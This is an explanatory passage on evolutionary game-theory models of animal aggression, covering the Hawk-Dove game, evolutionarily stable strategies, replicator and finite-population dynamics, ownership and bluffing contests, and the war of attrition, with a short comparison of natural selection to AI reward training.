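# The evolution of aggression in game theory and artificial-life simulations

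## What do aggression, spite and selection mean in these models?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others do. Biologists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, in large part to explain how animals fight. Economists and philosophers later adopted it because customs and beliefs also spread by copying. Artificial-life researchers, who study lifelike processes in computers and robots, simulate the same kind of contest. They let programs or simulated creatures compete, copy the successful ones with small random changes, and see which behaviours emerge after many generations.

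In these models, aggression is any behaviour that harms a rival or threatens to, whether or not the actor benefits. The definition doesn't require anger or intent, so it applies to both animals and computer programs.

### Why animals with dangerous weapons hold back

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why males of some species hold back in fights or have weapons that are awkward to use. Males that win fights gain mates, territory or rank, so one would expect natural selection to produce the deadliest possible weapons and fights to the death. In many snake species, however, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously but do not attack when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees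 to fight with them.

The ethologist Konrad Lorenz described a cichlid fish whose contests proceed in a fixed order from broadside displays to tail beating to a pulling match with locked mouths. Sometimes one fish lunges a few seconds early, while its rival's flank is still exposed, but stops before its teeth touch. The London Review of Books' *Evolution and Theory of Games*, a review of Maynard Smith's 1982 book, retells the case and adds that Lorenz probably exaggerated the importance of such restraint. Researchers agree that it occurs in some species but still dispute how often.

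Lorenz thought the benefit to the species was enough to explain why its members do not injure each other. The biologist Julian Huxley had argued in 1956 that dangerous weapons are rare because their use "would militate against the survival of the species". In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974), Maynard Smith took this to be the most common view.

A benefit to the species goes to every member, including one that breaks the rules. Suppose a single mutant cichlid bites the exposed flank. It wins more fights and leaves more young, and the young inherit the habit. The species may suffer, but the biter's descendants still multiply faster than its neighbours' descendants. Restraint could spread for the good of the group only if groups of restrained animals replaced groups of biters faster than biters spread within each group. Maynard Smith and Price thought this process,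 called group selection, was effective only in rather special circumstances. Restraint as widespread and elaborate as the oryx's therefore had to benefit the individual animal as well.

Maynard Smith listed two other possible explanations. One, which William Hamilton had pointed out, was that an excessively aggressive animal may injure its close relatives, who carry many of the same genes. The other was that the value of fighting hard depends on how many others fight hard, which biologists call frequency dependence. This makes fighting a game in the mathematical sense. The simplest version is the Hawk-Dove game, in which some animals always escalate and others always back down.

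### Selfish harm and spiteful harm

An aggressive act harms somebody. Whether it also harms the aggressor is a separate matter, and the answer largely decides whether selection can favour it. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, drew up a two-by-two diagram of social acts according to whether the individual and its neighbours gain or lose. With the names biologists now use, it looks like this:

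| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

Hamilton's example of altruism was a bird's alarm call, which probably makes the caller a little more conspicuous to the predator but greatly reduces the danger to a bird nearby. In 1964 only altruism and selfishness had names. The box where both sides lose was labelled "counter-selected", meaning that selection should eliminate such behaviour, and Hamilton did not call it spite until 1970. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) named the remaining box, where both sides gain, "mutual benefit", because "cooperation" and "mutualism" already had other meanings.

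West and colleagues also define gains and losses as absolute changes in the number of surviving offspring over a whole lifetime, so an actor does not gain merely by doing better than the animals around it. A stag that is badly bruised in a fight but wins a season's mates gains over its lifetime, so its aggression counts as selfishness.

Most aggression is selfish rather than spiteful. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) argue in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* that organisms that harm others usually gain something for themselves or their offspring, such as easier access to food or mates. This benefit can be easy to miss. Some biologists had proposed that animals hold "super-territories", larger than they can use, purely to shut others out, and had called this spite. Patel and colleagues reworked the model and found that a bigger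 territory reduces the number of young its holder can produce, but also reduces the number that rivals produce, so the holder's young face less competition for space. Measured in surviving offspring, the holder gained from enlarging its territory up to the size at which selection stopped favouring further increases, which makes the behaviour selfish.

Biologists have found very few clear cases of spite in Hamilton's sense. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* says this is partly because it is hard to show that the actor never benefits later.

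Game theorists often use "spite" more loosely, for behaviour that lowers the actor's own payoff in order to lower another's. The same act can therefore be classified differently under the two usages. Holding a super-territory is spiteful if we count only its immediate cost, but selfish if we count the holder's surviving young. A spiteful preference is a wish to see a rival worse off for its own sake, and a creature could have that wish and still profit every time it acted on it. West and colleagues insist on distinguishing such motives, and other mechanisms that drive behaviour, from the behaviour's effect on survival and reproduction.

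### Payoffs, strategies and stability

A payoff is the number a model assigns to an individual for the outcome of an encounter. In these models, payoffs determine fitness, the rate at which an individual or its strategy is copied into the next generation. Maynard Smith thought game theory was easier to apply to animals than to people because food, wounds and wasted time can all be measured, at least in principle, by their effect on how many offspring an animal leaves. Economists have to put money, injury and death on a single scale of human satisfaction, and there is no obvious way to do that.

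A strategy is a rule that specifies what an individual does in every situation it may meet. The individual need not think, since a gene or a line of code can encode the rule. A pure strategy sets one action for each situation, while a mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions, such as escalating in 30% of contests and retreating in the rest. Maynard Smith noted that a population can produce the same mixture either when every animal randomises or when 30% of the animals always escalate and the rest always retreat.

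The central concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Maynard Smith gave Price the credit for the idea, which he had met in an unpublished manuscript, and remarked that Price was "better at having ideas than at publishing them", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* record. Write E(A, B) for the average payoff to an individual playing A against one playing B. Then S is an ESS if two conditions hold for every alternative strategy M:

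1. E(S, S) ≥ E(M, S)
2. If E(S, S) = E(M, S), then E(S, M) > E(M, M)

While M is rare, almost every opponent plays S, so the first condition is that M must not do better against S than S does against itself. The second condition applies when the two do equally well against S. Selection then doesn't act against M while it is rare, and M can become more common by chance until mutants begin to meet each other. At that point S must do better against M than M does against itself.

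A game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why the tie-break is necessary. Two players each choose A or B, and each gets 2 if both choose A and 1 otherwise. In a population that plays only B, a lone A-player earns 1 like everyone else, so the first condition holds. Nobody can gain by switching alone, which makes "both play B" a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of ordinary game theory. But when two A-players meet, they each earn 2, more than anyone else, so A spreads. B therefore fails the second condition and is not an ESS.

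An ESS need not be good for the population, since everyone might be better off under another strategy that a mutant could exploit. A game may have several ESSs, in which case the one the population reaches depends on the starting mix of strategies. A game may also have none, as in rock-paper-scissors. When Maynard Smith ran a three-strategy game without an ESS on a computer, the population kept cycling.

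### How strategies spread

The ESS describes a resting point and leaves out how a population gets there. The usual description of the movement is the replicator equation. If x is the share of the population using a strategy, π is that strategy's current average payoff and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

dx/dt = x(π − π̄)

Under this equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average. The equation can be derived by calculating how shares change from one generation to the next. Suppose 20% of a population has fitness 3 and everyone else has fitness 2. The average is 2.2, so the first group's share in the next generation is 0.2 × 3 / 2.2, or about 27%. As the time steps shrink, this calculation becomes the equation, up to a factor that changes only the speed. With two strategies, the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂),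 where x is the first strategy's share. The strategy with the higher payoff therefore grows, and for a given payoff difference it grows fastest when the population is evenly split and slowly when either strategy is rare.

The equation uses only the difference between a strategy's payoff and the average, so adding ten units to everyone's payoff doesn't affect how strategies spread. A strategy can also take over while making everyone poorer. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Defectors beat the average as long as any cooperators remain. A population of cooperators with a few defectors therefore ends up all defectors, with a lower average payoff than it started with.

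The equation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses, so modellers have to add mutation separately. It also assumes a very large, well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma on a grid where individuals play only their neighbours. When the payoff was 2.8 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.1 for mutual cooperation, defectors filled the grid within six generations. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was cut to 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted, although defecting was still the better choice in any single encounter.

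Real and simulated populations are finite, so luck matters in them. The standard model here is the Moran process, which *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* describes. At each step, one individual is chosen as the parent, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and produces an identical offspring, which replaces another individual drawn at random. In a population of ten, where one individual has fitness 2 and the other nine have fitness 1, the fitter one has a 2 in 11 chance of being the parent, twice that of any other. But the individual to be replaced is drawn without regard to fitness, so a fitter mutant can easily die out before it leaves a single copy.

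*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics (2008)* sets out the usual formula for fitness in this process, 1 − w + wπ, which blends a background fitness of 1 with the game payoff π. The weight w is the strength of selection. When w = 0, the game has no effect and only chance determines which strategies spread. Without mutation, one strategy always takes over the whole population eventually. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* uses the term "fixation probability" for the probability that a single newcomer's strategy does so. In a population of N, a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage has a fixation probability of 1/N, because each individual is equally likely to found the line that takes over. Selection favours a newcomer's takeover when its fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

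A second finite-population model has individuals copy better-paid peers and leaves out birth and death. A randomly drawn individual with payoff F looks at a randomly drawn role model with payoff R and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[λ(F − R)])

This is the Fermi rule, as given in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons (2020)*. If the payoffs are equal, p is one half. When λ is 1, p is about 73% if the role model earns one unit more than the copier, and 27% if it earns one unit less. A larger λ makes p more sensitive to the difference in payoffs, and at λ = 0, p is one half whatever the payoffs are. *The Cooperation Ceiling (2026)* notes that, unlike the Moran process, the rule compares two payoffs directly, and the individual may keep its current strategy. Many simulations, including those in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, add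 mutation by letting the individual occasionally try a random strategy.

In large populations, it often matters little whether strategies spread by copying or by breeding. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that if individuals copy peers who have higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference, the population follows the replicator equation. It is less certain how well copying describes people. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, and others in which people respond to what their peers do but largely ignore their peers' payoffs.

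### Selection and training

Selection changes a population by copying some whole agents and discarding others according to how well they did, while each agent stays the same. Gradient training, the usual method for modern AI systems, keeps one agent and repeatedly adjusts its internal parameters in the direction that raises its reward. Under selection, agents compete for a share of the next generation, so a rival's failure can help an agent's strategy spread even if the agent's own payoff has not risen. In gradient training, a rival's failure matters only if it raises the agent's own reward, as it does when the designers reward winning. The distinction is not sharp, however. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, notes that when many agents learn from reward side by side, their combined behaviour approximates a replicator equation, with the expected rate of reward in place of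 fitness. A behaviour then becomes common because agents that have tried it keep it, without copying one another.

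## How much fighting does selection favour when fights can injure?

Maynard Smith and Price used a computer to test whether selection between individuals could produce restraint even in theory. They imagined a species with weapons that can cause serious injury. Its members can fight with conventional tactics such as wrestling, which rarely hurt anyone, or dangerous ones such as biting. Two equally strong animals take turns to use either kind of tactic or retreat, and an animal that retreats loses. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, and a seriously injured animal always retreats.

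They programmed five strategies:

- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and retreats as soon as the opponent does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent retreats.
- Bully attacks dangerously, turns conventional if the opponent hits back, and retreats if the opponent hits back again.
- Retaliator fights conventionally but answers a dangerous move with another.
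- Prober-Retaliator behaves like Retaliator, except that 5% of the time it tries a dangerous move unprovoked. It presses on if the opponent does not hit back and returns to conventional tactics if it does.

Winning was worth 60 points and a serious injury cost 100. A dangerous move that failed to injure left a scratch, which cost 2. Animals that escaped serious injury also earned up to 20 points if the contest was short, because they had saved time and energy. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the 15 possible pairings, with these average payoffs to the strategy named at the top:

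| | Mouse | Hawk | Bully | Retaliator | Prober-Retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against Mouse** | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| **Against Hawk** | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| **Against Bully** | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| **Against Retaliator** | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| **Against Prober-Retaliator** | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row shows the average points per contest that a rare newcomer would earn in a population where nearly everyone plays the strategy on the left. Among hawks, a hawk loses 19.5 points while a mouse gains 19.5 by leaving at once, so Hawk is not stable. Among Retaliators, no strategy earns more than the 29.0 that Retaliators earn from each other, and a hawk loses 18.1. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that Retaliator was an ESS and that a population would end up mostly Retaliators or Prober-Retaliators.

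A mouse among Retaliators, however, also earns 29.0, because mice and Retaliators never provoke each other. The second ESS condition then requires a Retaliator to do better against a mouse than another mouse does. The two do equally well, so strictly speaking Retaliator is not an ESS, and mice can become more common by chance. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliators take over once mice exceed 7% of the population. By the same arithmetic, bullies start to do better than Retaliators when mice reach about 25%, and hawks when they reach about 48%. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, applied the replicator equation to a simplified version of the game. They found that random drift towards mice can allow the aggressive strategies to spread again, after which the population may return to Retaliators and the cycle can restart.

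In 1975, Gale and Eaves raised a more serious objection, that a mixture of hawks and bullies is also stable. Maynard Smith and Parker accepted this in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). With the payoffs above, the mixture is about 58% hawks and 42% bullies, and both strategies earn 20.4 on average. A mouse would earn 19.5 in this population. A Retaliator would earn only 11.4, because it keeps fighting hawks until one of them is hurt. About a third of all meetings are between two hawks.

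The mathematician Zeeman, in *Population Dynamics from Game Theory*, found a similar result in a version with four strategies. Retaliator attracted the population only weakly, and adjusting the game to make Retaliator properly stable also made a mixture of hawks and bullies stable. The 1973 contest therefore shows that selection on individuals can maintain restraint once it is common, but not that restraint will evolve from any starting point. Maynard Smith and Parker thought the outcome in a given species would depend on how its ancestors behaved.

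### The Hawk-Dove game

Most later work uses a simpler game with two strategies. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or gets hurt. A dove displays but retreats if the opponent attacks. The winner gets a resource worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Two hawks have equal chances of winning, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. Two doves also have equal chances, but neither gets hurt, so each gets V/2 on average. These payoffs leave out the time doves spend displaying, which matters when rivals settle a contest by waiting.

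| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Let p be the share of hawks. A hawk earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average and a dove earns (1 − p)V/2. The difference is

hawk payoff − dove payoff = (V − pC)/2

An animal that plays hawk instead of dove gets all of V against a dove instead of half, and half of V on average against a hawk instead of nothing, so it gains V/2 whoever it meets. But it also risks injury whenever it meets a hawk, which reduces its average payoff by pC/2, where p is the share of hawks. If V is greater than C, hawks always do better and take over. If C is greater than V, hawks do better when their share is below V/C and doves do better when it is above, so the population settles at a share of V/C hawks.

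Maynard Smith and Parker also checked this result for animals that randomise. Suppose everyone plays hawk with probability V/C and a mutant does so with a different probability q. The mutant does as well as anyone against the population, so stability depends on the second ESS condition. The usual strategy meets this condition because it earns C(V/C − q)²/2 more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself, which is positive whenever q differs from V/C.

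With V = 2 and C = 10, hawks make up 20% of the population. Two hawks meet in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of encounters, and the average payoff is 0.8. If everyone were a dove, the average would be 1.0, but a lone hawk would earn 2 per meeting, so hawks would spread.

Fights occur in (V/C)² of meetings and each one inflicts an injury of C, so the expected injury per meeting is V²/C. When C exceeds V, more dangerous weapons cause less damage in total, because fights become rarer faster than injuries become worse. The table shows the outcome for a resource worth 2.

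| Cost of injury C | Hawks | Meetings that become fights | Injury cost per meeting | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Animals do worst when an injury lowers fitness by exactly as much as winning the prize raises it. Every animal then fights, and the injuries cancel out the winners' gains.

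This result depends on both hawks running the same risk. Maynard Smith and Price expected Hawk to become an ESS if the chance of serious injury from a single dangerous move rose from 10% to 90%, because the animal that struck first would usually disable its opponent before it could retaliate. They thought species with such dangerous weapons were probably rare, because selection to spare relatives would work against the weapons. The simple formula also assumes a large population of constant size whose members inherit their behaviour. Selection can favour a different amount of aggression in small populations or in populations that grow and shrink, and animals that learn from reward may settle at a different proportion of hawks.

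### Pure hawks and doves, or animals that mix

A hawk share of 20% can come from a mix of pure hawks and pure doves or from animals that randomise. Once the share is right, the replicator equation favours neither arrangement, because all the animals then get the same payoff. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, point out that the payoffs are equal only at that exact share. Doves do better if there are slightly more hawks, and hawks do better if there are slightly fewer.

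In a finite population, chance keeps moving the share of hawks away from its balance at V/C, which slightly favours animals that mix the two strategies. If the hawk share is h, an animal that plays hawk with probability V/C earns C(V/C − h)²/2 more than the population average, whether there are too many hawks or too few. Some theorists had therefore expected that mixers would be almost certain to take over in large populations. In 1998, Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith found in simulations that mixers won more often than chance would predict, but far from always.

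Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, explained why the chance that mixers take over levels off as the population grows. The advantage of mixing comes from random fluctuations, which are smaller in a larger population. The advantage therefore shrinks, but so does the noise that could overwhelm it. When V is half of C and the population starts with equal numbers of hawks, doves and mixers, their formula gives mixers about a 51% chance, compared with 33% if selection played no part.

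Mixers have a greater advantage over longer periods. By the same formula, a single mixer that appears among N pure hawks and doves takes over with a probability of about 1.7/N, compared with 1/N for a newcomer with no advantage. Pure hawks and doves almost never displace an established population of mixers. But Nunn and colleagues also allowed mutants to play hawk with any probability. A group that plays hawk more often than V/C can then coexist with one that plays it less often, for a time that grows exponentially with population size. A population of mixers and a population split between more and less aggressive groups can therefore both last, and the overall rate of fighting is not enough to tell which one a species has.

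### Why owners usually win

In the basic game, the two animals have no way to agree who should give way. Suppose instead that the first to arrive owns the territory, and that each animal is the owner in half of its contests. Under the rule biologists call Bourgeois, an animal plays hawk as owner and dove as intruder. When everyone follows this rule, owners keep their territories without a fight, so the average payoff is V/2.

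To check whether Bourgeois is stable, compare what each kind of mutant would earn:

- A hawk takes V from intruders but must fight owners. Its average payoff is (3V − C)/4, which is less than V/2 whenever C is greater than V.
- A dove gets V/2 when it is the owner and nothing when it is the intruder, or V/4 on average.
- An animal that follows the reverse rule, giving way as owner and attacking as intruder, earns (2V − C)/4.

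With V = 2 and C = 10, Bourgeois animals earn 1.0 against each other, while the three mutants earn −1, 0.5 and −1.5 against them. The population regains everything it lost to fighting in the Hawk-Dove game. Bourgeois can also invade the mixture of 20% hawks, because Bourgeois animals do as well as the others while they are rare and better once they begin to meet each other.

However, the reverse rule, in which owners give way to intruders, is just as stable, because an owner that resists will face an intruder that is ready to fight. The model requires only a difference that both animals can see, and does not favour the first arrival.

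Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, argued that treating V and C as fixed leaves out part of the answer. A territory is worth less if intruders constantly challenge its owner, and an animal without one loses less by waiting if owners often die. In their model, only territory owners breed and the loser of a fight may die, so behaviour changes both the value of a territory and the number of animals competing for it. The reverse rule remained stable under some conditions, but evolution most often led to complete or partial respect for owners when it started from a population in which everyone fights over everything. Under partial respect, owners always defend their territories and intruders sometimes challenge them.

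Maynard Smith and Parker described a field experiment by Gilbert on the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon*. Males in California occupy hilltops where females come to mate, and a strange male normally leaves soon after the occupant challenges it. Gilbert let two males use the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day. They fought a long and physically damaging contest, as one would expect if each behaved as the owner.

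Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while another male watched. The second male avoided a fight when Kummer let him in. When the same two males later swapped roles with a different female, the male who had been with her first again kept her, so a difference in strength probably doesn't explain the results.

Biologists still disagree about how much ownership matters by itself. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith said that other researchers had worked hard to show that territories are worth more to their owners. He thought this was sometimes true but usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest anyway. By 2006, according to Kokko and colleagues, most researchers had come to the opposite view. Owners usually differ from intruders in some other way. For example, a butterfly that holds a sunny spot may be warmer and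 so better able to fight. Kokko and colleagues judged the experiments inconclusive because they often could not separate an animal's willingness to fight from its success in fighting.

### Judging an opponent's strength

Differences in strength can prevent fights even when evenly matched animals would always fight. Suppose both animals know which is larger, and the larger wins a fight with probability x. If the prize is worth V and an injury does harm C, a smaller animal that fights expects (1 − x)V − xC, while one that retreats gets 0. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the smaller animal should retreat if C/V is greater than (1 − x)/x. If the larger animal wins three fights out of four, the smaller should retreat once the harm from an injury exceeds a third of the prize's value. Two equally strong animals would always fight unless the harm exceeded the prize's full value.

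Size can settle contests even when animals often misjudge it. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a population in which the larger animal always wins but each animal misjudges its relative size one time in three. The rule "attack if the opponent looks smaller, retreat if it looks larger" was stable when the harm from injury was between about a fifth and 18 times the value of the prize. Some fights still occurred because both animals sometimes thought they were larger. How well size predicted the winner mattered less than how well the animals could judge it. If both animals can see clearly which has the bigger horns, they can settle the contest that way even when horn size is a poor guide to fighting ability.

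Sometimes rivals can find out which is stronger only by fighting. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, two rams butt heads in rounds for a prize worth 10, and losing successive rounds reduces a ram's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the stronger ram wins every round, the loser should leave after the first. If the stronger ram wins 70% of rounds, a ram should stay until it has lost the third. When the rams are equal and learn nothing from a round, 28% of rams leave after losing the first round and 72% continue until they have lost the fourth.

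Funnel-web spiders appear to judge each other's weight before fighting by vibrating the web they are competing for. The lighter spider then retreats. Maynard Smith reported that gluing a small lead weight to a spider's back can turn a likely loser into a winner. Damselflies fit the theory less well. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games*, in American Scientist, describes contests in which the biologist Marden compared males with different reserves of fat, an indicator of strength. The weaker male gave up in more than 90% of encounters. If the males were comparing themselves with each other, close matches should have lasted longest, but Marden found no such pattern. Perhaps each male continued until its own reserves ran low.

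If size settles contests, animals can gain by looking larger than they are. Maynard Smith and Parker found that when an injury reduces fitness by more than the prize raises it, a mutant with a mane that exaggerates its size always spreads, provided that rivals cannot detect the bluff and the mutant avoids fights it would lose. Selection can then favour animals that detect the bluff, but these animals sometimes start fights that deceived animals would avoid. In one version of the model, the ability to detect bluff spread only if an injury reduced fitness by less than twice as much as the prize raised it.

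Apparent recklessness can work the same way. In the 1973 table, the best reply to a hawk is to leave at once, so an animal gains if others mistake it for one. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that this might explain threat displays that look like uncontrollable rage. Rivals would benefit from challenging an animal that is bluffing, which gives an advantage to a signal that no animal can fake. Maynard Smith and Price proposed musth in male elephants as a possible case. During musth, a male is dangerously aggressive, a dark fluid runs down his face, and other elephants keep away.

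### Fighting in front of others

Animals such as Siamese fighting fish and nightingales pay attention to other animals' contests. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reports that Rufus Johnstone of the University of Cambridge found in a 2001 model that such eavesdropping increases violence. Many researchers had expected it to reduce violence, since a bystander can learn whom to avoid. Johnstone added eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game. They play dove against an animal that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost.

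Baker, Dall and Rankin (2012), in *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict*, give formulas for the resulting population. With V = 2 and C = 10, the population is 20% hawks, 49% eavesdroppers and 31% doves. About 12% of meetings become fights, three times as many as without eavesdroppers, and the average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.41.

Eavesdroppers avoid some fights. Animals in this population play hawk about 45% of the time, so about 20% of meetings would be fights if they chose independently. But when others eavesdrop, a victory also makes the next opponent more likely to back down. Johnstone wrote that this reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource", and a more valuable resource makes aggression more worthwhile.

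The model assumes that opponents are unrelated and that eavesdroppers make no mistakes. Baker and colleagues found that when opponents are very closely related, doves take over and fighting stops. They also found a narrow set of conditions in which eavesdropping reduces fighting: the harm from an injury is only slightly greater than the value of the prize, opponents are moderately related, and eavesdroppers are wrong almost half the time.

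### When animals fight to the death

V and C both depend on what an animal can expect if it leaves without fighting. As Maynard Smith explained in 1974, the value of a territory in these models is the difference between an animal's breeding success there and in the next best place. An animal that can find another territory nearby therefore gains little by winning. C is larger for an animal that expects many more chances to breed, because an injury puts those chances at risk.

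Maynard Smith and Price considered how their results would change with an animal's mating prospects. Their original payoffs were 60 for winning, 0 for retreating unhurt and −100 for serious injury, which represented males with more than one chance to mate. In Hawk-Dove terms, V is 60 and C is 100, so the stable share of hawks would be 60%. For a long-lived species with many opportunities to mate, they suggested changing the payoff for serious injury to −500, which would reduce the share to 12%. For an animal that fights only once in its life, retreating is as bad as being injured, so both score −100. Winning is then worth 160 more than retreating, and injury is no worse than retreating, so Hawk is the best strategy however severe the injuries are.

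Kokko and colleagues found something similar when they allowed fights to be fatal. Respect for ownership broke down completely when animals without territories died young, owners lived long and intruders rarely came across a territory to contest. An intruder in this position, which they called a "desperado", is unlikely to live until a territory becomes vacant, so it loses little by risking its life.

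Red grouse are a difficult case for this explanation. Males compete for territories in autumn, and Maynard Smith and Parker cited evidence that those without one usually die during the winter. More aggressive males also get larger territories. The theory would predict severe fighting, but Maynard Smith and Parker could find no obvious increase in the risk of injury for more aggressive birds. They did not know what stopped selection from making grouse steadily more aggressive. Aggression might make it harder to find a mate, but they doubted this was the reason, since grouse could presumably evolve to attack only other males.

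## How long should rivals hold out when the only cost is time?

When two doves meet in the Hawk-Dove game, they display at each other and one of them gets the resource, but the game doesn't specify what determines which one. Maynard Smith took up this question in 1974 and distinguished displays from tournaments, such as pushing matches between deer with locked antlers, which the bigger and stronger animal wins. In a display, the animals either do not touch or learn little from touching about who would win a real fight, and the one that goes on longer wins.

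His model of a display is known as the war of attrition. Two animals compete for a prize worth V, and each chooses in advance the longest time it will stay. The animal with the higher limit wins when the other leaves. Displaying uses up time and energy, so until then each animal loses one unit of payoff per unit of time. If V is 10 and the limits are 7 and 4, the winner gets 10 − 4 = 6 and the loser gets −4.

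### Why no fixed limit is stable

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and every animal has a limit of about 4, with tiny random differences deciding who wins. Each animal wins half its contests, so its average payoff is 5 − 4 = 1. A mutant that stays until 4.1 wins every time and gets 10 − 4 = 6, so longer limits spread.

But limits cannot keep rising. Once everyone stays for 8, the average payoff is 5 − 8 = −3, and a mutant that leaves at once does better with 0. Everyone leaving at once isn't stable either, because a mutant that stays a moment longer gets the whole prize after almost no extra wait.

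### Deriving the stable distribution

A stable population must therefore contain a mixture of limits, or animals that choose their limits at random. Every limit in use must earn the same, since selection would otherwise favour the better ones. Let p(x) be the probability density of limits in the population. An animal with limit m then earns on average

E(m) = ∫₀ᵐ (V − x) p(x) dx − m ∫ₘ^∞ p(x) dx

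The first term covers rivals that leave before m, and the second covers rivals that outlast it. The distribution follows in three steps:

1. If all limits earn the same, E(m) does not change with m. Setting its derivative to zero gives V p(m) = ∫ₘ^∞ p(x) dx.
2. Write S(m) for the integral on the right, which is the share of animals with limits above m. Since p(m) = −S′(m), the equation becomes S′(m) = −S(m)/V.
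3. Every animal has a limit of at least zero, so S(0) = 1. The solution is S(m) = e^(−m/V), which gives p(m) = (1/V) e^(−m/V).

This is the exponential distribution with mean V. Under it, an animal still displaying leaves at a constant rate of 1/V per unit of time. With V = 10, staying another 0.1 units costs 0.1 and brings a 1% chance that the rival gives up a prize worth 10, so the cost equals the expected gain.

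The expected gain and loss from waiting a little longer remain equal however long the contest has lasted, because the time already spent is lost whatever the animal does next and its rival is no more likely to leave in the next moment than it was at the start. About 37% of animals have limits above 10, so they are prepared to lose more by waiting than the prize is worth.

Since every limit earns the same against this population, stability depends on the second ESS condition. Maynard Smith showed that the population resists any mutant with a fixed limit. With V = 10, its members earn at least 1.9 more against such a mutant than the mutant earns against its own kind. He did not check mutants that randomise differently. According to *Chris Cannings* (Bishop, Broom and Southwell, 2019), Maynard Smith mentioned to Cannings, a mathematician, that the argument was incomplete, and Bishop and Cannings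 published a full proof in 1978.

Lecture notes by Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, contain a short version of the proof. Let F(x) be the probability that a resident's limit is at most x, and G(x) the same for a mutant. Against a mutant, the resident does better than another mutant would by

∫₀^∞ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx

A square cannot be negative, so the resident has the advantage unless the two distributions are identical.

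### Why the expected gain is zero

An animal that leaves at once gains nothing and loses no time. Its average net gain is the same however long it is prepared to wait, so the expected net gain from competing is zero.

When the prize is worth V = 10, the animals' time limits average 10, but contests are shorter on average because each ends at the lower of the two limits. A contest lasts longer than x only if both limits exceed x, which has probability e^(−2x/10), so the average contest lasts 5. Each animal therefore loses 5 on average, and their average combined loss equals the value of the prize. About 14% of contests last longer than 10, and in those even the winner would have done better to leave at once.

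Maynard Smith argued that the value of the prize, V, is only the difference between winning and losing. For a piece of food, that is the energy the loser must spend to find another one. He was answering the objection that, if the prize is food and the cost is energy, the population would burn all the energy it ate and starve.

Suppose an animal can raise 30 offspring in a contested territory and 20 in a poorer one, so the value of winning, V, is 10. Competitors would raise 25 offspring on average if contests took no time, but the time they spend contesting reduces the average to 20. They survive, but they do no better than if the good territory did not exist. Maynard Smith noted that the group would do best if its members displayed only for a very short random time.

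### Why animals should hide how long they will stay

Contests would be much shorter if each animal showed at the start how long it meant to stay and the one with the lower limit left. But if a display takes no extra effort and rivals believe it, every animal should signal that it will stay forever. Maynard Smith therefore asked whether an animal would gain by revealing its limit truthfully and then sticking to it.

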